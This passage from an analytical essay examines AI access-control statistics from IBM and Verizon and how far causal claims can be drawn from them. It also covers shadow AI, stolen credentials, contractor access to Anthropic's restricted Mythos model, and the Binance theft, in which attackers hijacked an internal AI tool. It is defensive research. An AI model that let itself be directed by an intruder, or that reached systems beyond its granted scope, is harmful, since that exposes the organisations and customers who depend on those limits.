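where 1 would mean no association. Put another way, 4% of the companies with controls had an AI-related breach, compared with 32% of those without. If the controls caused that whole difference, they would prevent about seven in eight AI-related breaches.

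But the two questions probably differ. The 92% is about "proper" controls, while the 40% seems to be about using any. IBM reports the 40% in a separate passage about control over where AI systems run and who can reach them. A company whose only control was a chatbot password might count as using access controls in one answer and as lacking proper ones in the other.

If 40% of the companies with an AI-related breach had some access controls, but most of those controls weren't proper, then 40% of the other companies must also have had some controls, and the odds ratio is 1. The published figures are therefore consistent with either a very large association or none.

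IBM has worded this inconsistently before. In the headline of its 2025 press release, IBM (2025) described the 97% as lacking "proper" AI access controls, but in the text below it described them as not having AI access controls in place. IBM also wrote in one part of the 2025 report that 63% of organizations lacked AI governance policies, and in another that 87% had no governance policies or processes to mitigate AI risk. Anyone who wants to rely on the odds ratio would first need the two survey questions from Ponemon and the number of companies that answered each.

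### What else could produce the gap

Even if the questions match and the odds ratio is 0.09, there are several ways to get a ratio that low without the controls preventing any incidents.

The companies described their own controls after the breach. It would be awkward for a security chief to tell an interviewer that attackers had got into the company's AI system even though its access controls were proper. In some cases, the type of breach nearly rules out that answer. IBM (2026) lists cloud misconfigurations among the two most common causes of AI-related breaches, at 27%, and a misconfiguration that lets a stranger in is arguably an access-control failure by definition. If the 126 companies had really had proper controls as often as the others, about 61 of them would have had them. For only ten to report proper controls, five in six of those 61 would have had to decide afterward that theirs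 weren't proper, which is a large share but not an absurd one.

Better overall security could also explain part of the gap. A company that limits access to its AI models probably also checks its cloud settings and vets the plug-ins it connects. Compromised plug-ins, applications and APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange requests) were tied for the most common cause, at 27%. Such a company might have avoided those breaches even without AI access controls.

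Company size could bias the comparison in either direction. A large bank has more security staff to set up controls than a small one, but it also has more AI systems that could be attacked. A company that uses hardly any AI is unlikely to have either an AI-related breach or AI access controls, so including such companies would make controls look less useful than they are.

The sample also contains no companies that avoided a breach. This can create an association out of nothing. Imagine 10,000 companies, half of them with AI access controls, and suppose the controls do nothing, so that 2% of each half has an AI-related breach. The companies with controls are larger and better at noticing ordinary breaches, so 10% of them report one, compared with 4% of the rest. A study that recruits only breached companies will find 100 AI-related breaches in each half, but 500 ordinary breaches among companies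 with controls and 200 among those without. The odds ratio comes out at

$$\frac{100/100}{500/200} = 0.4,$$

which looks like strong protection from controls that do nothing.

This error alone would be unlikely to produce a figure as low as 0.09, because companies with controls would have to report ordinary breaches about 11 times as often as the others. The study could also understate the benefit of controls. If good controls prevent ordinary breaches too, many of the companies they protected never entered the sample.

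IBM acknowledges most of these limits in the methodology section of its 2025 report. It didn't draw a statistical sample, so margins of error don't apply, and it didn't test whether companies that declined to take part differed from those that did. It also left out variables that might explain the results. IBM's conclusions are less careful. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) quotes IBM's researchers as writing that identity controls have fallen behind the spread of AI and that "the outcome is predictable." The outcome may well be predictable given how permissions work, but this survey isn't evidence that it is.

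### Are breaches cheaper with access management?

IBM also estimates how much various security measures reduce the cost of a breach. In the 2026 report, identity and access management was associated with a breach cost $225,622 (about 4.5%) below the average of $4.99 million. In 2025 the difference was $189,838. Every company in the study had a breach, so these figures can't show whether access management prevents breaches.

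It's also unclear whether access management made the breaches cheaper. IBM compares each measure with the average separately, without adjusting for the others. The 2025 report lists 21 measures associated with lower costs, and the reductions add up to about $3.8 million, most of the cost of an average breach. A company can't save that much by adopting all 21. Well-run companies probably tend to have many of these measures at once, so the reduction listed for each measure also includes the effects of the others and of good management.

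On the 2025 list, "quantum security tools" were associated with a cost reduction of $196,951, slightly more than access management. These tools mainly protect data against future quantum computers, which criminals weren't using to break into companies in 2024. Some of the tools may have other benefits, such as finding old encryption that needs replacing. But since a defense against a nearly nonexistent threat was associated with a reduction this large, the similar figure for access management is weak evidence that it lowers costs.

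The people interviewed also estimated the costs themselves, and the study excludes very small and very large breaches. The 2026 edition covers breaches of between 2,590 and 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). It would leave out both a teller who opens her ex-husband's file and an agent that leaks all 400,000 of the bank's customer files.

### How common is insider misuse?

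Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* gives a better sense of scale than IBM's survey because it collects cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate breaches. It covers 22,624 confirmed breaches, mostly from November 2024 to October 2025. Verizon classifies 766 of them as "privilege misuse," in which insiders deliberately abuse their access. That is 3% of breaches, down from 7% in the 2025 edition.

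The fall doesn't mean that insiders are behaving better, because the number of misuse cases may have fallen a little or even risen while the total number of breaches grew by 86%. The 2025 edition covered only 12,195 breaches, according to Verizon (2025). Seven percent of that is about 850 misuse cases. The edition's cover, reproduced in Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2025), gives 6%, which would be about 730. Verizon had since added contributors and collected more data in bulk from ransomware and extortion campaigns, which are mostly the work of outsiders. It also attributes part of the decline to changes in how well its contributors can detect and report malicious insiders.

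Insiders, including those who made honest mistakes, were involved in 12% of breaches, down from 18%, but the number of such breaches probably rose, from roughly 2,200 to 2,700.

Where Verizon knew the motive for the misuse, it was convenience in 60% of cases and financial gain in 33%. In a typical convenience case, an employee emails company data to a personal account to work from home. Narrower permissions would do little to prevent this if she needs the data for her job.

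These figures leave out abuse that nobody noticed, and insiders are hard to notice because they use access they are supposed to have. Verizon recommends reviewing the recent activity of employees with sensitive access when they resign, and reports that this simple check has caught numerous breaches in its dataset. A company that doesn't check may have just as much misuse and report none of it. Companies are also harder to compare because those with better access controls tend to have better logging, and so find more of their misuse.

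Access controls may matter more against outsiders. Verizon found that attackers used stolen or otherwise abused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, excluding errors and insider misuse. Narrow permissions would limit what those attackers could reach, but Verizon doesn't report how many of the breached companies had such permissions, so its data can't show how much damage they prevented.

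### Surveys by companies that sell controls

IBM sells identity and security products, so it has a commercial interest in these findings. That is a reason to look closely at the questions asked, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong. Other vendors go further than IBM. Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026) concludes from IBM's report that "AI adoption without governance, not AI itself, is the primary cost driver," and ends by offering a demonstration of the company's own AI access controls.

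Kiteworks bases its case partly on the average cost of breaches, which was $5.33 million for those involving AI and $4.70 million for the rest. But these figures compare breaches with and without AI, while the claim is about companies with and without governance. Testing it would require comparing the costs of AI-related breaches at companies with and without proper controls, and only about ten of the companies that had such breaches had those controls.

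Vendors of agent security have an obvious reason to run surveys on whether companies with excessive agent permissions have more incidents. The same person usually rates the permissions and reports the incidents at once, so an incident can affect the rating. In an invented example, 200 companies take part, half of them give their agents overly broad permissions, and 20% of each half has an incident, so the permissions make no difference. After an incident, managers look hard at their permissions, and 36 of the 40 affected managers call them excessive, as do only 40 of the managers at the other 160 companies. The vendor can then report that 47% of companies with excessive permissions had an incident, compared with 3% of the rest.

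A survey could avoid this by taking each agent's permissions from configuration records dated before any incident, and by counting incidents under a fixed rule. Without such a rule, "incident" could mean anything from a deleted database to an odd email that someone caught in time. The choice of respondents could also skew the results, since a vendor's customers may have bought its product because something went wrong, and people who agree to a survey about agent security may be unusually worried about it.

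### A study that would settle it

Verizon writes in its methodology that proving causality "is best left to randomized control trials." A company that already plans to introduce access controls could run such a trial by introducing them in stages and choosing the order at random.

Suppose the hypothetical bank wants to replace its mortgage agent's broad permissions with task-scoped ones. For the first three months, it only changes the logging, making it equally detailed in all 50 branches. Then, every two months, ten randomly chosen branches get the narrow permissions, until every branch has them. (A company without branches could do this by department.) During the rollout, the bank can compare branches with and without the new permissions in the same month. If the lab releases a better model halfway through, the release affects both groups, so the bank won't mistake the model's improvement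 for an effect of the permissions.

The bank shouldn't rely on reported incidents, since branches differ in how much they notice and admit. It could instead have reviewers read a random sample of the agent's tasks from every branch and mark each time the agent opened or changed a record that the request didn't cover. The reviewers shouldn't know which permissions a branch had, so someone would first have to remove the "access denied" messages from the logs. For misuse by staff, the bank could plant a few fictional customer files that nobody has a reason to open, and count the employees who open them.

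Serious breaches are too rare to serve as the main measure. If controls halve the rate of some event, a study needs roughly 50 events without controls and 25 with them to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and more if the events cluster in a few branches. If one in 50 companies without controls has a serious AI-related breach each year, the study would have to follow 2,500 of these companies and 2,500 with controls for a year. A single bank has to count smaller events, such as an agent opening the wrong customer's file, and assume that reducing them also reduces serious breaches.

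The bank should also count the legitimate tasks that the new permissions block, and check whether employees move work to tools it can't see.

Insurers could make the best comparison short of an experiment. They ask companies about their security before selling them a policy, and later learn which ones make a claim. Their records therefore include companies that were never breached, and descriptions of controls written before anyone knew which companies would be. Companies that buy insurance still differ in size and general competence, and some may exaggerate their controls to get a lower price. But an insurer with a few thousand business customers could compare similar companies with and without AI access controls, which IBM's published figures don't allow.

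## Which misuse do internal permissions miss?

A trial at the bank would count only what happens in systems the bank controls. It would miss a loan officer copying a mortgage application into her own chatbot account, and it would record an improper search ordered by the chief executive as an ordinary, authorized request. A permission check can only compare the requests that reach it with the rules that someone at the bank has written.

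### Personal accounts

Shadow AI is employees' use of AI tools or accounts that their organization hasn't approved, such as the loan officer's own chatbot account. The database returns the loan application because she is allowed to read it, and the bank's controls don't cover what she does with it afterward.

In its 2026 report, Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on their company devices, up from 15% a year earlier. The 45% includes everyone who uses AI regularly, "authorized or not," although Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), presents it as use of unapproved AI. A better measure of shadow AI is the share of users who reached AI services through non-corporate accounts, which was 67%. If both figures describe the same people, about 30% of all employees regularly use AI at work through an account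 their employer doesn't manage. The share using non-corporate accounts was slightly higher the year before, but so many more people now use AI that the number on personal accounts has probably more than doubled.

Verizon also has data from software that flags company information leaving a device. Shadow AI was the third most common non-malicious insider action in that data, and its share had grown fourfold in a year. Employees most often submitted source code, followed by images and structured data such as tables. The bank's programmers may therefore pose a greater risk than its tellers, especially if the code they submit contains a key like the one the agent found at PocketOS.

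Strict controls could lead more employees to use personal AI accounts for work. A loan officer whose approved assistant refuses half her requests has a reason to use the one on her phone. Many Claude Code users already switch off permission prompts to avoid them. But people may also use personal accounts out of habit, or because their employer offers no AI. Verizon's figures don't distinguish between these explanations, because they don't link each employee's behavior to the employer's rules.

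The bank could test whether its new permissions push staff toward outside AI services. During the staged rollout, it could count visits to those services from each branch's computers and anonymously survey staff about AI use on their phones. Without these checks, the bank could conclude that misuse had fallen when it had only moved. If tighter permissions prevented 50 improper lookups but led staff to send 60 customer files to personal accounts, the bank's logs would show only the drop in lookups.

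The most promising remedy is to give employees an approved assistant that is good enough for their work, and to block uploads from company computers to personal accounts. The bank could also email employees the same night they paste a customer's file into the wrong account, as the hospital did when staff opened a record improperly. They may well not know the rule, and a quick message would teach them. Employees could still get around these measures by photographing the screen.

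### Stolen credentials

When a thief signs in as a loan officer, the permission system treats him as the loan officer. Anthropic says that some of the misuse it saw in the months before September 2026 involved stolen or misappropriated credentials belonging to its enterprise customers, but it didn't say how many cases there were. Such cases are hard to spot, according to Help Net Security, because each request made with a stolen key looks ordinary on its own.

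Narrow roles limit how much of the bank's data a thief can take, but some thieves want to use its AI model instead. A criminal who uses the bank's API key to get help with an attack on someone else never opens a customer file, so his activity doesn't appear in the database log. If the bank's agent makes 10,000 requests a day and he adds 50, the bill rises by only half a percent. The content of his requests would reveal the misuse, but only if the bank or the AI lab examines it.

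Better login checks would help less than Verizon's 39% figure suggests. That figure counts breaches in which attackers abused credentials at any stage. They first got in that way in only 13% of breaches, so they had usually started with some other method. Programs are a particular weakness because they can't confirm a login on a phone. Fewer than half of the organizations in IBM's 2026 study were actively securing "non-human identities," the accounts and keys that programs use.

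The bank can make stolen credentials less useful with tokens that expire quickly and work on only one machine. It can also give each key a spending cap and a list of permitted uses, so a key for mortgage reminders stops working when someone uses it to write code. Spotting a careful thief still requires comparing requests over days or weeks, which is one purpose of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

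### Contractors and suppliers

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the general public because it could carry out cyberattacks. Only selected partners were supposed to have access. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

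Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed where the model was from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

Anthropic at first confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment. According to The Next Web, it told reporters it had no evidence that the access had reached its core systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity center (Cal-CSIC), adds that Anthropic reported revoking the access. The central claim is probably true, since there was access to revoke, but the details about the contractor and the guess still come from Bloomberg's source.

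Anthropic could have had an accurate list of approved partners and still lost control of the model, because a vendor's staff and systems controlled who got in through the vendor. If the published account is right, narrower permissions in the vendor's environment would have helped. A contractor who needs one model shouldn't be able to reach another by working out its location.

A bank has the same problem with the firms that maintain its software or answer its phones. Third parties played a part in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, up from about 30%, though many of those breaches had nothing to do with a contractor's login. Verizon also found that only 23% of third-party organizations had fully fixed missing or badly configured multifactor authentication on their cloud accounts, and that they took almost eight months to resolve half of the problems with weak passwords and misconfigured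 permissions.

The bank might not be much safer if it ran more of the AI itself. IBM found similar rates of security incidents in companies' open-source and vendor-supplied AI, although every company in its study had suffered some kind of breach.

The bank can require contractors to use accounts it issues, one per person, each set to expire when the contract ends unless someone renews it. Such a rule would have helped Memorial Healthcare, where someone used a departed worker's login every day for a year. For work that has to happen on the supplier's systems, the bank can send only the records the job requires and get a contractual right to inspect the supplier's logs. The bank will still depend on the supplier to report a problem promptly.

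### The theft at Binance

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, one of the world's largest exchanges. Binance (2026) published its initial findings five days later. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied it.

The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials. But the attackers had already learned what he worked on and who his colleagues were. In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a job, and interviewed him for a position at a company that didn't exist. He downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

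*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on October 20 the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two developers on the wallet team. On October 29, they used stolen credentials to reach the service that authorizes transfers.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the AI tool was the only new part of the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he says people have spent years asking what attackers could do with their own AI, but few have asked what they could do with the victim's. The other steps involved a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad, and Segal said "none of it required a model."

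The AI tool was not necessarily the main cause, even if Segal is right about what was new. Binance is withholding some technical details to avoid helping other attackers, so it is hard to judge how much the tool contributed. An ordinary administrative program with the same access might have served the attackers just as well. If one of the permissions was too broad, as Segal says, narrowing it might have prevented the theft even after the attackers hijacked the tool.

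A hijacked internal tool is another confused deputy. Other systems accept its requests because the company installed it, and they can't detect that an outsider is now directing it. An AI tool may be especially useful to an intruder because it takes instructions in plain language and often connects to many systems, so the intruder doesn't need to learn how each one works. The bank should assume that someone will eventually take over its mortgage agent, and ask what that person could reach. An assistant that helps one employee should have no access to a colleague's computer unless the colleague approves it.

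The system that moves the money needs limits of its own. According to Binance, an internal alert about large transfers came before the transfer of 18,270 bitcoin that night. An alert only starts an investigation, but a cap on transfer size could have held the bitcoin until a second person released it, provided the attackers couldn't remove the cap.

Binance suspended withdrawals, but the attackers had already created authorizations that worked outside its normal withdrawal system. The last unauthorized transfer went through at 23:56 UTC, almost four hours after the first. A bank can revoke an agent's token in seconds, but that doesn't undo any permissions an intruder has already used it to create elsewhere.

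By November 3, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, and Binance had promised to cover customers' losses. It had also tightened its controls on employees' devices and the wallet service, and was planning an independent review. Until that review is finished, most of the public information about the theft comes from Binance itself.

Segal also suggests a cheaper measure, which is for companies to promise in advance not to punish employees who report a job interview they suspect was a trap. An employee might delay reporting because she would have to admit that she was looking for another job, perhaps on a company laptop. Segal has no information that such a delay happened at Binance. The same promise would be useful for shadow AI, since the employee who pasted a customer's file into a personal account is the most likely to know about it.

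### Orders from management

Deliberate misuse by insiders accounted for 3% of the breaches in Verizon's data, which doesn't include misuse that nobody noticed. Access controls can catch some insider misuse when, for example, a bank teller acts alone. They are much weaker when the person misusing the AI is in charge of the controls.

Suppose the bank's chief executive wants to know who told a journalist about its bad loans. He orders the security team to have an agent read every employee's email and list anyone who seems unhappy. An administrator grants the permission, a second manager approves the search, and the audit log records the search accurately. Separation of duties depends on each of these two people being able to refuse, but both report to the chief executive, who can replace them if they object. He can also shorten the time the bank keeps the log.

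AI may make this sort of order easier to carry out. Reading thousands of mailboxes by hand would take a large team, and any member might refuse or tell someone. With an agent, one willing employee is enough. The model might refuse, but the search could look like a routine leak investigation from the prompt alone.

Binance is an example of the wider problem, though the case did not involve AI. In 2023, the company pleaded guilty to violating sanctions and anti-money-laundering laws, agreed to pay $4.3 billion, and accepted government-imposed monitors. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty to failing to implement proper oversight, stepped down as chief executive, and later received a four-month prison sentence. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. Citing multiple sources and internal documents, Fortune (2026) reported in February that Binance's own investigators had found evidence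 of more than $1 billion going through the exchange to entities tied to Iran, and that Binance had fired investigators. This doesn't prove why they were fired, but internal investigators generally work for someone who can dismiss them.

A company can't fire a government monitor for reading a log it would rather hide. But monitors usually arrive only after a company has been caught, while bank regulators can examine a bank at any time. An examiner could ask to see every search of staff email that an AI agent ran in the past year, and who requested each one.

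The AI lab, another outsider, can suspend the service. But the Defense Department dispute showed that a powerful customer may reject a supplier's limits on lawful uses. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, an alert about a suspicious search could go to the security team that ran the search.

Employees can report misuse that an outside monitor would never think to look for. Tips already uncover more fraud than audits do, but a tip about the chief executive needs to go to someone else. European Union law requires companies with at least 50 workers to have a reporting channel, and it protects people who go straight to the authorities about breaches of the EU rules it covers. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in larger cases. These protections depend on what the employee reports, so someone who objects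 to an unpleasant but legal use of AI may get none.

Computer-crime law is poorly suited to misuse that managers direct. After *Van Buren*, the federal offense depends largely on whether a person had access to the information, and managers who order misuse usually grant that access. Laws that prohibit what the access is used for are more useful, because a manager can't make it legal for employees to violate sanctions or discriminate against borrowers. Zhao's conviction shows that prosecutors can also hold a leader responsible for failing to build proper controls.

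The bank's board can prepare for this by having the head of internal audit report to non-executive directors, requiring an outside lawyer's approval for searches of staff email, and sending a copy of the audit log to a custodian outside the company. The chief executive could still order the search, but he couldn't delete the custodian's record of it.
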